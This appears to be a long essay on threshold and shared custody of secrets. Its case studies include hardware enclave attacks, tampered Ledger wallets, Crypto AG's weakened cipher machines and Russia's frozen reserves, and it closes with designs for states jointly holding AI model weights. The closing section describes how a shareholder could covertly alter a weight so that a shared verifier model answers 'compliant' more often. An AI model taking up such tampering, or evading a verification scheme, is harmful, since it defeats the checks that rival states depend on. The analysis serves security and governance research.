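AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, published in May 2026, describes the first step as a "legacy attack" that firmware has prevented since 2021. Newer firmware does prevent it, but an attacker who controls the machine can reinstall the old firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD's expert saw no need for action because that step depended on the first. This seems a weak reason, because the two steps together defeat the feature meant to make old firmware harmless. Shen and Qin did not show that later generations have the same problem, so a network can protect itself by refusing Milan processors.

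This result is worse than the interposer attacks in terms of how many separate compromises an attacker needs. An outsider using interposers has to get into five server rooms to steal five shares, whereas an intruder who already controls five hosts can attack their enclaves remotely from one place. In that case, the enclaves no longer add much protection.

### Nvidia's processors and mixed suppliers

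AI models run mostly on graphics processors, and Nvidia has extended secure enclaves to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's system protects a model's weights in the main processor, in the graphics processor's memory and on the links between them. This makes the system an obvious candidate for holding weights that several parties share.

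But Nvidia's system also needs an Intel or AMD enclave on the main processor, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out in its study of the H100. That enclave handles the data first and controls the graphics processor, so breaking it undermines Nvidia's protection too. The TEE.fail researchers got past Nvidia's attestation this way, without breaking an Nvidia chip.

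Using two manufacturers in this way increases the risk, because a serious flaw in either one's product is enough to break the protection. Gu and colleagues also found the system hard to assess, because Nvidia keeps most of the design secret. Shareholders who distrust each other would have to take Nvidia's word for much of how it works.

Spreading shares between Intel and AMD machines would help against a flaw like the one in Milan, but it has the same limits as running two validator programs. In a 5-of-9 scheme, one maker must supply at least five machines, so a flaw in its chips could expose enough shares to recover the key. A threshold of six would force an attacker to break both makers' chips, but a flaw in either could then stop the scheme from working.

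TEE.fail worked against both makers because both use the same kind of memory encryption. The 2022 survey noted the same pattern in older attacks, many of which exploit features common to nearly all fast processors. Like separate programming teams, chip designers with the same goals can end up with the same weaknesses.

### Physical access and a state's own machine

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks from their threat models. They designed these enclaves for data centres, where guards, locks and contracts keep strangers away from the servers. A bank that rents a machine from a cloud company mostly fears hackers and careless administrators, and the enclave helps against both. Protecting against someone with tools and unlimited time would be slow and expensive, and most customers would not pay for it.

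Vendors also partly choose the limits of what their enclaves promise. In December 2025 AMD released firmware updates against another attack that required physical access, but still described the attack as outside its threat model (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Updates could reduce that risk but can't replace the memory encryption.

The makers' defence does not help when the enclave is meant to restrain the person with physical access. A state that holds a share keeps the machine in its own building, where it can open the case unobserved at any time, and it can buy identical servers to practise on. It could also afford much more than a $1,000 device. Gu and colleagues list opening a chip's package to probe the memory inside as outside Nvidia's threat model. They note that this would be difficult and might destroy the chip, but a government might accept losing a few chips.

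Whether this matters depends on what the machine contains. If it holds only the state's own share, the state gains little by breaking into it. The state could already decide how to use that share, apart from any rules the enclave might have imposed, such as refusing to sign without a recorded request, and it would still need k−1 other shares.

The danger is much greater in a machine that reassembles the key, like the device in Shamir's cheque example, or one that runs the model. Gu and colleagues note that a graphics processor can work only on data held in readable form in its own memory. A state that houses the machine running a jointly held model has physical access to all the weights. If that state can defeat the enclave, the effective threshold is one state, however many had to agree to start the machine.

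The host can also turn the machine off. Nvidia's protection, like Intel's and AMD's, does not cover availability, so whoever controls the only machine can single-handedly block use of the weights.

### The tampered Ledger wallets

A threat model that assumes the owner will guard the device also leaves out everyone who handled it before the owner. In October 2026, thieves emptied more than 300 cryptocurrency wallets on devices made by Ledger, a large manufacturer of hardware wallets. They took an estimated $86 million to $93 million, or roughly $300,000 per wallet.

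White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that Ledger said the victims appeared to have bought their devices from CryptoBilis, a reseller in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. The company confirmed that at least one device "contained an unauthorized hardware implant". Independent researchers took several devices apart and found an extra chip and an antenna. These captured the seed phrase, a list of words from which anyone can recreate a wallet's keys, and sent it to the thieves over a mobile phone network.

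Buying from the same seller was enough to expose the owners together, even if they did not know each other, use the same password or visit the same website. Keeping the device off the internet, the main reason to buy one, did not protect them because the implant had its own connection. Ledger has not shown who installed the implants or whether the reseller knew, but the danger to buyers would be the same either way.

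The original chip was still in place. If the test for a genuine wallet is a signature from that chip, a tampered wallet would probably pass, because the test doesn't cover anything added beside the chip. The servers in the TEE.fail experiments passed Intel's checks with an interposer attached for much the same reason.

Checks do catch outright copies. In a separate case, crypto.news' *Researcher uncovers fake Ledger Nano S modified to siphon crypto assets* reports that a fake from a Chinese marketplace failed Ledger's "Genuine Check". But a code on the packaging sent buyers to a fake version of Ledger's app, which would not have shown them the warning. Buyers therefore have to get the checking program from someone other than the seller.

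Ledger had known for years that resellers were a possible weak point. Rashid (2018), in *Breaking Ledger Security Model*, showed that someone who had a wallet before its buyer could tamper with it. Krebs on Security (2018) reports that, at the time, Ledger's chief technology officer had publicly said it was safe to buy from many sellers other than Ledger, including those on Amazon and eBay. A government could also arrange access to a wallet in a hotel room or at airport security, two other places where Rashid said someone could tamper with it.

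These wallets had individual owners, but a multisig can fail in the same way. Someone setting up a 2-of-3 wallet may well buy all three devices in one order. If there is a 5% chance that the seller tampers with all three, the chance of theft is also 5%, compared with 0.73% if each device carried an independent 5% risk. Even if the owner keeps the devices in three cities, the effective threshold is one, because a single seller can compromise them all.

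Buying directly from the manufacturer removes the reseller from the supply chain, but it makes every shareholder who does so depend on the same manufacturer.

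## Crypto AG: many states, one compromised vendor

Unlike Ledger, the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG deliberately sold most of its customers insecure products. Its machines were supposed to scramble governments' messages so that only someone with the right key could read them. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in equal shares. (Dobson (2020), in *Operation Rubicon*, dates the purchase to 4 June, and Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* has joint ownership starting on 12 June.) The BND withdrew in 1993, and the CIA was the sole owner from June 1994.

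The German broadcaster ZDF, The Washington Post and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020, using a 96-page CIA history and a set of BND recollections. The Swiss parliament's delegation for overseeing the intelligence services (GPDel) later obtained the CIA history. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), treats the history as authentic but finds it often imprecise, and sometimes wrong, about Switzerland. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, find it compelling that the CIA and BND accounts match on the essentials, since the two services disagreed about parts of the story.

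Dover and Aldrich count over 120 countries that bought the machines. Swissinfo's *How manipulated Swiss tech shaped world politics* gives more than 100, and the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring give over 60, perhaps for a shorter period. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) puts the company's share of the non-communist market at 70 to 80%.

The customers included India and Pakistan, as well as Iran and Iraq, which were at war for most of the 1980s. None of these governments would have trusted its rival with its secrets, but all of them sent those secrets through machines from the same supplier. Crypto AG was not a threshold scheme, but if nine of its customers had each held a share of a key and protected it with one of these machines, the CIA would have needed to compromise only one company to recover the key. Looking at which states were allies would not have revealed this connection.

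### How a weak machine could look sound

The arrangement began before the purchase, with an informal agreement in 1951 between Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, and William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved, and older, weaker ones to everybody else. The Americans later took over some of the design work. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, designed the inner workings of a machine that Crypto AG released in 1967.

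The machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys, but the NSA still had to intercept each message and do the calculations to break it. Dover and Aldrich reject early accounts in which the machines had back doors or gave away their keys. A buyer who opened the case would therefore have found a cipher machine working as its designers intended, with no transmitter or extra chip like those in the tampered Ledger wallets.

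The weakness was mathematical. Many machines of the period used shift registers, circuits that turn a short key into a long stream of seemingly random bits, which the machine combines with the message. Suppose a machine mixes the output of three registers, each with 2²⁰ possible starting positions. Guessing all three at once means trying up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. But if the mixing is slightly uneven, so that the final stream agrees with one register more than half the time, an attacker can test that register alone and then the others, which takes at most about three million guesses. Codebreakers call this a correlation attack, and Jacobs reports that the countries sharing Crypto AG's designs commonly used it. Academic cryptographers didn't publish the technique until the 1980s, so customers could not have looked it up for at least the first decade after the purchase.

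Jacobs gives fuller figures for the Aroflex, a secure, NATO-approved machine made by the Dutch company Philips. Dutch codebreakers helped to alter the cipher for the commercial version, nicknamed Beroflex, and Philips chose their proposal because it changed the original least. Breaking a message then meant finding which of 2²⁴ (about 17 million) systems of equations had a solution. Philips built a chip that tested each system in 150 steps at a million steps per second, so the search took at most 42 minutes. Belgium had the secure version and voluntarily replaced it with the weak one for its diplomatic messages.

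### What the owners read

The evidence is best for the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina's navy and diplomats used two Crypto AG models, the HC550 and HC570. The BND had passed the cipher's details to Maximator, a signals intelligence alliance of five European countries, so the Dutch could read Argentine messages before the war. A directly involved Dutch source told Jacobs that a specialist then travelled to GCHQ, the British signals agency, and explained how the machines worked, but a BND officer wrote that Britain had got the method from the Americans. Jacobs suggests that Britain may have asked both, and that the Dutch answered first.

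Historians agree that Britain read the messages, but how much this mattered is less certain. The CIA's historian called it critical to Britain's success, and a BND author claimed that the operation influenced, if not decided, the outcome, though each was writing about their own service's achievement.

During the war the Argentines found out, but they could not quickly replace all their machines, so they began changing keys every hour instead of every three days. This helped because a codebreaker needs a certain amount of text under one key, and an hour's messages might not provide enough. Replacing keys did little for Chainflip, whose attacker could copy them from the validators' computers.

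Iranian students took 52 Americans hostage in Tehran in November 1979, and Algeria mediated. Iran and Algeria were both Crypto AG customers. Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the NSA, recalled that the agency could answer President Carter's questions about Iranian thinking "about 85 percent of the time". Inman was in a position to know, but he was recalling events from some four decades earlier. His figure is also the share of questions answered, not of messages read, and some of the answers may have come from other sources.

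The claim about Camp David is the hardest to check. In September 1978 Carter brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel there to negotiate. Dover and Aldrich write that the Americans read Egypt's messages to other Arab states in real time, and that Carter therefore knew where he could get concessions. Officials singled out this episode, but Dover and Aldrich concede that they cannot yet show the details of the intercepted cables. Even with the cables, it would be hard to tell what Carter would have achieved without that intelligence.

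The operation has probably received too much credit in other cases. After the 1986 bombing of a West Berlin discotheque, President Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages, which the leaked histories linked to Crypto AG. Dutch codebreakers told Jacobs that they had never seen Crypto AG traffic from Libya, but they had not intercepted those messages and couldn't rule out the link. A BND author wrote that Iran had used the company's machines for messages about the 1991 murder in Paris of a former prime minister, but Jacobs' source said the Iranians had used a hand cipher.

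Some of the messages the owners read contained evidence of atrocities. *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (National Security Archive, 2020) reports that the buyers included the South American dictatorships that worked together to hunt down their opponents. Dobson notes that the CIA and BND knew a great deal about these abuses and did not act.

### Why the buyers did not find out

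Switzerland was neutral and had a reputation for good engineering, so few buyers expected its companies to work for the CIA. The sale of the company went through a law firm in Liechtenstein, and at first only Hagelin, his son and the general manager knew of it. In 1994 the Swiss police questioned 21 people but could trace the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who owned the company since autumn 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. It kept using what it knew to read other countries' messages.

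In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and had weaknesses built into machines for export. The Swiss army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove the allegation nor finally refute it. Its examiners found that the circuit did not match the user documentation, which was consistent with tampering but could also have been a mistake in the manual. Most buyers had no warning from an insider, and many had fewer experts than the Swiss.

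Buyers who doubted their machines usually took their concerns to the vendor. Argentina repeatedly summoned Crypto AG's engineers to discuss weak ciphers, and the engineers applied "fixes" that the NSA and BND had approved. Most of the engineers did not know who owned the company. When they questioned the designs, managers told them the designs came from consultants at Siemens, the German electronics company. In 1977 an engineer went to Damascus and actually fixed the weaknesses that Syria had complained about, and the chief executive dismissed him.

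Public warnings also had little effect. James Bamford, an American journalist, described an agreement between the company and the NSA in a 1982 book, and Crypto AG dismissed the claim as a rumour meant to put countries off good Swiss machines. Some governments may have suspected the truth and accepted it. Pakistan worried more about India reading its messages than about the United States doing so. Dover and Aldrich think Argentina made a similar calculation about Chile, but that calculation looked much worse once the Americans and Europeans were helping Britain.

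Changing supplier was expensive and might not have helped. According to Jacobs, Western intelligence services controlled most of the few companies selling such machines. A government that bought half its equipment from Crypto AG and half from Philips would have had two vendors, but the Americans could have read messages encrypted on either one's machines. Checking who owned a vendor would not have been enough, since Philips weakened its machines without belonging to an intelligence service.

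The operation began to unravel in March 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about it. The BND arranged his $1 million bail, but after his release the company dismissed him and he took his suspicions to the press. By 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts.

### The states that stayed away

The Soviet Union and China did not buy Crypto AG's machines, which Dover and Aldrich attribute to suspicion of the company's origins. The Soviet Union had also been warned in 1960, when two NSA employees defected to Moscow and announced that the United States was reading its allies' messages. Both countries used their own ciphers, which were much harder for the NSA to break, and the agency bought faster computers partly to attack them. Dover and Aldrich list the Soviets among the operation's direct or indirect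 beneficiaries, but say their role is still poorly understood.

A state that builds its own equipment avoids sharing a vendor's weakness, but its own designs may be worse. Most governments had far fewer cryptographers than the Soviet Union, and the NSA saw little need to buy Crypto AG because it thought most of the company's customers couldn't secure their messages anyway. Mistakes in use can also ruin a good cipher. Turkey used French machines with a system that is unbreakable if each key tape is used only once, but it reused the tapes.

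Whether home-made equipment is safer than a shared vendor's depends on how likely it is to fail. Suppose a shared vendor has a 5% chance of being compromised, which would expose every share. The table shows the chance that an attacker obtains enough shares if each state builds its own equipment instead and failures are independent.

| Scheme | 10% risk per state | 20% risk per state | 30% risk per state |
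|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 2% | 9.9% |

Two rivals can each use equipment four times as risky as the vendor's and still be slightly safer than if they both bought from the vendor. At six times the risk, all three schemes are less safe than using the shared vendor. The calculation also makes home-made equipment look safer than it is, because one very capable agency could attack all the weak designs, and its success against one would suggest that it could break others.

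### What inspection and open designs change

Governments no longer have to choose between a vendor's secret cipher and one of their own. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 from a design by Belgian cryptographers, is public, so any cryptographer can look for weaknesses in it. A buyer can encrypt a sample message with a known key on both the vendor's machine and its own computer, then check that the results match exactly. The discrepancy that puzzled the Swiss examiners would now show that the machine was faulty, whatever the reason, because it departed from a published standard.

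This only works if the buyer insists on the standard. Philips sold the PX1000, a pocket device that originally used a strong published cipher. The NSA paid Philips tens of millions of dollars to buy the rights and remaining stock from the manufacturer and to sell a version with an NSA cipher instead.

A machine can also apply a sound cipher to bad keys. Suppose it generates its own keys but secretly draws them from a set of only 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Each key looks random, and the sample message encrypts correctly. The buyer would have to collect roughly a million keys before a repeat was likely, while the vendor could try the whole set on modern computers. States can avoid this by generating their own keys on equipment they trust.

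Publishing a cipher still does not reveal what the processor running it does. A chip manufacturer could deliberately introduce a flaw like the accidental ones researchers have found in secure enclaves. Dover and Aldrich's interviews suggest that by 1996 the CIA had pressed American computer makers to build in weaknesses, to make up for the access it was losing at Crypto AG. The evidence is thin, but this would be a natural replacement.

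Rival states can all inspect an open design without trusting each other, but if they all use it, they depend on the same mathematics, just as blockchains that use the same elliptic curve do. If each state builds its own hardware, they no longer share a manufacturer, but they still depend on the same mathematics.

GPDel concluded that Switzerland should buy its encryption from Swiss-controlled companies that develop and make their products in the country. It believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could test the equipment and influence its design. But another Swiss manufacturer did sell insecure devices to the federal government, including its intelligence services. The authorities closed those security gaps once they learned of them. GPDel also considers the state's own expertise indispensable, including the ability to break other people's ciphers.

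## Russia's frozen reserves, 2022: many custodians, one alliance

Unlike most of Crypto AG's customers, who did not know who owned the company, Russia's central bank knew that foreign governments might cut it off from its money, and it had been preparing since 2014. It still lost access to about half of its reserves within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

A country's reserves are the gold and foreign currency that its central bank keeps for emergencies, when it may need to support the exchange rate or pay for imports. Apart from gold, they are mostly bonds and deposits recorded in other institutions' books, so the central bank can spend them only if those institutions follow its instructions. Russia spread its reserves among many institutions for much the same reason that a key scheme has many holders, which is to limit the harm if one fails or refuses.

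### Where the reserves were

The Bank of Russia's (2022) report on managing its reserves listed $585.3 billion of assets as of 30 June 2021. Apart from the gold, they were mainly in eight currencies, and the bank dealt only with borrowers that the main rating agencies graded A or better.

| Where the borrower was based | Share of reserves | Joined the freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (gold in the bank's own vaults) | 21.7% | No |
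| China | 13.8% | No |
| France | 12.2% | Yes |
| Japan | 10.0% | Yes |
| Germany | 9.5% | Yes |
| United States | 6.6% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 4.5% | Yes |
| Austria | 3.0% | Yes |
| Canada | 2.8% | Yes |
| International institutions | 5.0% | Unclear |
| Other countries | 10.7% | Some |

The seven countries marked "yes" held 48.6% of the total, though none had more than 12.2%. If each had an independent 10% chance of freezing Russia's money, the chance of all seven doing so would be 1 in 10 million, but if they decided together, it would be 1 in 10.

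The credit rule may have made this worse. It protected Russia against borrowers who could not pay, but many of the governments with the best ratings are American allies, and in 2022 they refused to pay even though they were able to.

The bank had been worried about sanctions for years. Its summary of its work in 2021 (Bank of Russia, 2022) shows that it cut the dollar's share of its assets from 41.6% at the end of 2013 to 10.9% at the end of 2021. Over the same period, gold rose from 8.3% to 21.5% and the Chinese yuan from nothing to 17.1%. Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share* reports that the euro's share also rose in 2021, by 4.7 percentage points to 33.9%, while the dollar's fell by 10.3. Moving from dollars to euros would have helped if the United States had imposed sanctions alone, but it did not help when the EU joined in.

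The Bank of Russia had a good reason to hold some reserves that were highly exposed to sanctions and some that were less so. The bank explains that supporting the rouble takes the currencies in which Russia trades and borrows, mainly dollars and euros, and that these are also the most exposed to sanctions. It therefore aimed for two "safety cushions", one for a financial crisis and one for a geopolitical crisis (Bank of Russia, 2022). In 2022 Russia had both kinds of crisis at once, and the bank could not use the first cushion.

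### Two days from statement to freeze

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later the European Commission and the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy promised measures to stop the Russian central bank using its reserves to undermine their sanctions (European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures*, 2022). Japan joined the next day, so the pledge now included every member of the G7 group of rich democracies (US Trade Monitor's *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia’s Central Bank*, 2022).

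On 28 February the EU banned transactions involving the Russian central bank's reserves and assets (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334*, 2022). The American ban came the same day (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia*, 2022). It covered assets in the United States and any that American people or companies held elsewhere, so moving dollars to an American bank's branch in a neutral country would not have protected them. Canada's ban also took effect that day, and Department of Finance Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022) called it the first time anyone had sanctioned a G20 country's central bank in this way.

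The allies cut off Russia's access to the reserves without having to seize them. Each government ordered the institutions in its own territory to stop carrying out Russia's instructions, while Russia remained the legal owner. In key-scheme terms, the allies acted as a blocking set and locked Russia out.

Estimates of the amount frozen vary. *Immobilised Russian assets*, from the EU's foreign service (EEAS), gives about €260 billion for the G7, the EU and Australia, which Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) converts to about $300 billion. *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets*, a European Parliament briefing by Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida (2025), puts the worldwide total at up to nearly €300 billion. According to Bloomberg, Russian officials said the allies had frozen about half of $642 billion.

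These figures are hard to reconcile with the bank's own. Gold and yuan made up about 39% of its assets at the end of 2021, when its reserves were $630.6 billion, so roughly $390 billion was in other currencies. Some of that may have been held at international institutions or in countries that did not join the freeze. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the bank stopped publishing its reserve management reports in March 2022 to reduce the risk of sanctions (Bank of Russia's *Disclosure of Russia’s international reserves*, 2022).

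### Euroclear's share

The published breakdown also hid a second concentration, because it sorted assets by the borrower's country rather than by who kept the records. A French government bond counted as French wherever Russia stored it. The list does not name Belgium, but Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, records who owns bonds and shares and collects the payments on them. It holds about €185 billion of the €260 billion frozen, or about 71%.

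Euroclear, a Belgian company, had no vote on the freeze and was bound by Belgian and EU law to carry it out. It held so much of Russia's reserves that a single EU regulation could immobilise most of what the whole alliance froze. Even if Japan, Britain and North America had stayed out, Russia would have lost access to about €210 billion.

Euroclear has since been cautious in every argument about the money. Most of the bonds have matured, and it has to deposit the resulting cash with Belgium's central bank. In November 2026 its chief executive warned that transferring the assets could bankrupt the company, since they make up over 80% of its balance sheet (Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ*, 2026).

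### What Russia could still use

The gold was in Russia, so no foreign institution could refuse to hand it over. The yuan assets depended on China, which did not join the sanctions. Together they were worth about $240 billion. Nabiullina, the central bank's governor, told parliament in April 2022 that this was sufficient.

The reserves Russia could still use did not fully replace the frozen money. Its central bank admitted that losing its dollars and euros limited its ability to support the rouble. The bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, made exporters sell 80% of their foreign earnings and restricted transfers abroad. These measures steadied the financial system, but at the expense of ordinary borrowers and businesses.

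Interfax (2026) reports that gold reached 43.3% of Russia's reserves in December 2025, almost entirely because its price rose. That makes the gold worth about $327 billion, up from $133 billion at the end of 2021 and more than the usual estimate of the frozen assets. The official reserve total still includes the frozen assets, even though the central bank has little control over them.

Russia's yuan reserves added only one holder outside the alliance, China, which could freeze all of them with a single decision. *Russia’s foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, notes that Russia had about a quarter of the yuan reserves held by central banks outside China. Just three parties controlled most of Russia's reserves: the alliance, China and Russia itself.

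### Who can end the freeze

At first the EU had to renew its part of the freeze every six months, and any one of the 27 governments could have ended it by refusing. In threshold terms, keeping the money frozen took 27 of 27 votes.

The freeze nevertheless lasted through about seven renewals. If each government had an independent 5% chance of refusing each time, the chance that all 27 would approve one renewal would be 25%, and the chance that they would approve all seven would be about 1 in 16,000. Either each government was much less likely to refuse, or their decisions were linked. Both are probably true, since a government that refused would have had to face 26 partners it needed for other things.

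To avoid relying on this forever, the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) on 12 December 2025. The regulation bans any transfer of the assets and has no fixed end date. It is based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the population. Fortune (2025) described the change as a way to stop Hungary and Slovakia from vetoing support for Ukraine.

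The ban can end only when Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations for Ukraine's reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Even then, the Commission must propose ending it and the member states must vote. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, points out that the assets would stay frozen even if the EU's other sanctions on Russia lapsed.

This reversed the default. Before December 2025, one friendly government could have freed Russia's money by refusing to renew the freeze at a deadline. Now the money stays frozen unless a large majority of the governments change their minds. The custodians, assets and owner did not change, so an inspector who looked only at those would not have noticed any difference.

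Russia's central bank is challenging the regulation in the EU's General Court (case T-150/26; Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). Some European legal scholars also think the EU chose the wrong article. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is foreign policy, for which Article 122 gives the EU no power. If the court agreed, the freeze would presumably depend on the older sanctions again, and so on the agreement of all 27 governments. In September 2026 the bank also challenged a rule that blocks its €200 billion claim on Euroclear (Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear*, 2026). The Commission's first review of the December 2025 regulation is due by the end of 2026.

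### Allies who agreed to freeze but not to confiscate

The allies froze the money four days after the invasion but did not agree on what to do with the profits until October 2024. Under that deal, the G7 lent Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the income on the frozen assets. The EU reasoned that this income came from the freeze itself and did not belong to Russia, so using it did not breach the immunity that protects one state's property from another. The allies have never agreed to take the underlying assets.

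Caprile and colleagues describe how governments divided over confiscation in 2025. Leaders in Britain, Poland and the Nordic and Baltic countries were open to it. Belgium, France, Luxembourg and Germany, where most of the EU's share is held, opposed it, as did Italy. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, said it would be "an act of war". France's parliament passed a non-binding resolution in favour, but its president was against it. Canada's early support had weakened, and the United States under President Trump looked likely to move away from its previous support.

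By December 2025 the Europeans also had to guard against their ally, the United States. Fortune reports that the open-ended freeze kept anyone from using the money in peace negotiations without European approval, at a time when American and Russian envoys had drafted a 28-point plan.

EU leaders hoped that month to use the assets to back a large loan to Ukraine, but De Wever strongly opposed this, and they agreed on €90 billion of loans by another route. Four EU countries tried again in August 2026 (Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*, 2026). The ministers' letter accepted that no member state should carry undue financial risk (Blackburn, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, 2026). Belgium objected within days. In October De Wever told his parliament he was "certain" that the Commission would not reopen the question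 (The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*, 2026), and the EU began looking elsewhere for another €70 billion for Ukraine (Абрамович, *«Вогнемет» від бельгійського прем’єра*).

A freeze is reversible and costs little, and each government can impose it on its own institutions. Confiscation would be permanent, and most of the countries involved would have to change their laws first. Belgium and Euroclear would face most of the lawsuits, which is a large part of why governments have frozen the reserves rather than confiscated them. The European Central Bank has also warned that confiscation could make other countries' central banks reluctant to hold euros.

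### Is a bloc one holder?

The alliance behaved almost exactly like one holder when it refused Russia access to its reserves, and Russia would have been right to count it as one. But it has behaved like a committee in deciding whether to take the money, with Belgium holding something close to a veto.

Unlike key holders, Russia's custodians each controlled a separate part of the money, so there was no threshold to reach, and each one that joined the freeze made the loss bigger. In a k-of-n scheme, one more ally can take a coalition from no control to full control. Members can also change sides. An assessment made in 2022 would have counted the United States as the alliance's leading member, but by the end of 2025 the EU was writing rules partly to keep decisions about the money in European hands.

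Europe's difficulty in agreeing on confiscation is less reassuring than it looks, because the governments that wanted the money had to persuade parliaments, central banks and a nervous Euroclear in public, and expected to defend the result in court. Allies with enough shares of a key, such as one protecting AI weights, would not have to do any of this. A few officials could combine the shares in secret, and the other holders might never find out.

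## How custody of AI weights could be split among states

The clearest reason for rival governments to put an AI model in joint custody would be that they all rely on it to check each other. Suppose two rivals sign a treaty limiting how they train AI systems. Each wants to inspect the other's data centres without revealing its own code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise the possibility of an AI system that both sides trust to do the evaluation. It could examine confidential material and report only whether a state had kept to the treaty, although they caution that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

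Each side could instead do its own checking. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, aided by satellite images and intercepted signals. This avoids joint custody, but satellite images can't show what a training program contains.

A shared verifier is useful only if no state can copy it, alter it or run it alone. A state that could run either a stolen copy or the official one alone could keep changing its records until the model passed them. If it could alter the model, it could also make the model miss violations.

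If two rivals hold one share each and both must agree to an inspection, the accused state can veto its own. A 3-of-5 threshold avoids this, because blocking an inspection takes three refusals.

Designers have five main ways to split custody. They differ mostly in where the readable weights end up.

### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

The simplest design keeps the weights in one encrypted file and divides the key:

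1. Whoever has the readable weights generates a random 256-bit key, encrypts the file and deletes the original.
2. They split the key by Shamir's method and give each state a share.
3. When k states agree to run the model, they send their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into its AI chips.
4. Afterwards the machine deletes the key and the readable weights.

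This adds almost no overhead, since a share is 32 bytes long and the model runs at full speed. A burglar with the stored file and k−1 shares can't open it. But everyone has to trust whoever did the first step and whoever can reach the machine in the third, and nobody can prove they have deleted something. The machine has the same weakness as the device in Shamir's cheque example, and it holds the whole model as well as the key.

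### Splitting the weights themselves

A dealer can instead apply Shamir's scheme to every weight in the file, so that each state holds one share of each weight. A share is about as large as the weight itself. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. At one byte per weight, each state would store 2.8 terabytes, and nine states would store about 25 terabytes in total, which is not expensive.

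This design doesn't rely on a cipher, so a mathematical breakthrough would not expose the stored weights. But a dishonest holder can change the weights without knowing them. In the first section's 2-of-3 example, shareholders 1 and 2 hold 10 and 2. They recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 18, or 7 modulo 11. If shareholder 1 adds one to its share, it hands over 0 (11 modulo 11) and the result is 9. Each unit it adds raises the recovered secret by 2, whatever the secret is. A state that knew which weight made the model more likely to answer "compliant" could increase that weight this way. The defence is to take a fingerprint of the file before splitting it and check the rebuilt file against that fingerprint.

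The states still have to reassemble the weights on some machine to run the model, so splitting the weights leaves them as exposed during use as splitting only the key does.

### Giving each state part of the network

A neural network works in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving different layers to different parties. If Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who runs them through his. Neither shows the other any weights, and either can stop the model by refusing to run their part. This adds minimal computation, and the parties exchange only the numbers that pass between their layers.

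The protection depends on how hard it is to rebuild the missing part. To measure this, Martic and colleagues assumed an attacker with the training data and everything except the other party's weights. They trained a network, replaced one layer or block with fresh random numbers, and trained it again until it performed as well as before. They then divided the computation used in retraining by the computation originally needed to reach the same performance. A result near 0 means the split gives almost no protection, and 1 means the attacker saves nothing compared with training from scratch.

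Recovering full performance took about 40% of the original training cost in many of the experiments, which covered two image classifiers and three game-playing systems. Recovering lower levels of performance was often much faster. The game-playing systems were harder to rebuild, partly because a damaged system no longer produces the expert games it needs to learn from. The type and location of the missing weights mattered more than their number, which made little difference.

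The 40% is an upper limit, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few ways of retraining and expected that much faster ones exist. Their networks were far smaller than today's language models. A government might well pay 40% of the training cost, and a state that only wanted to rehearse for an inspection might manage with a cheaper, rough copy.

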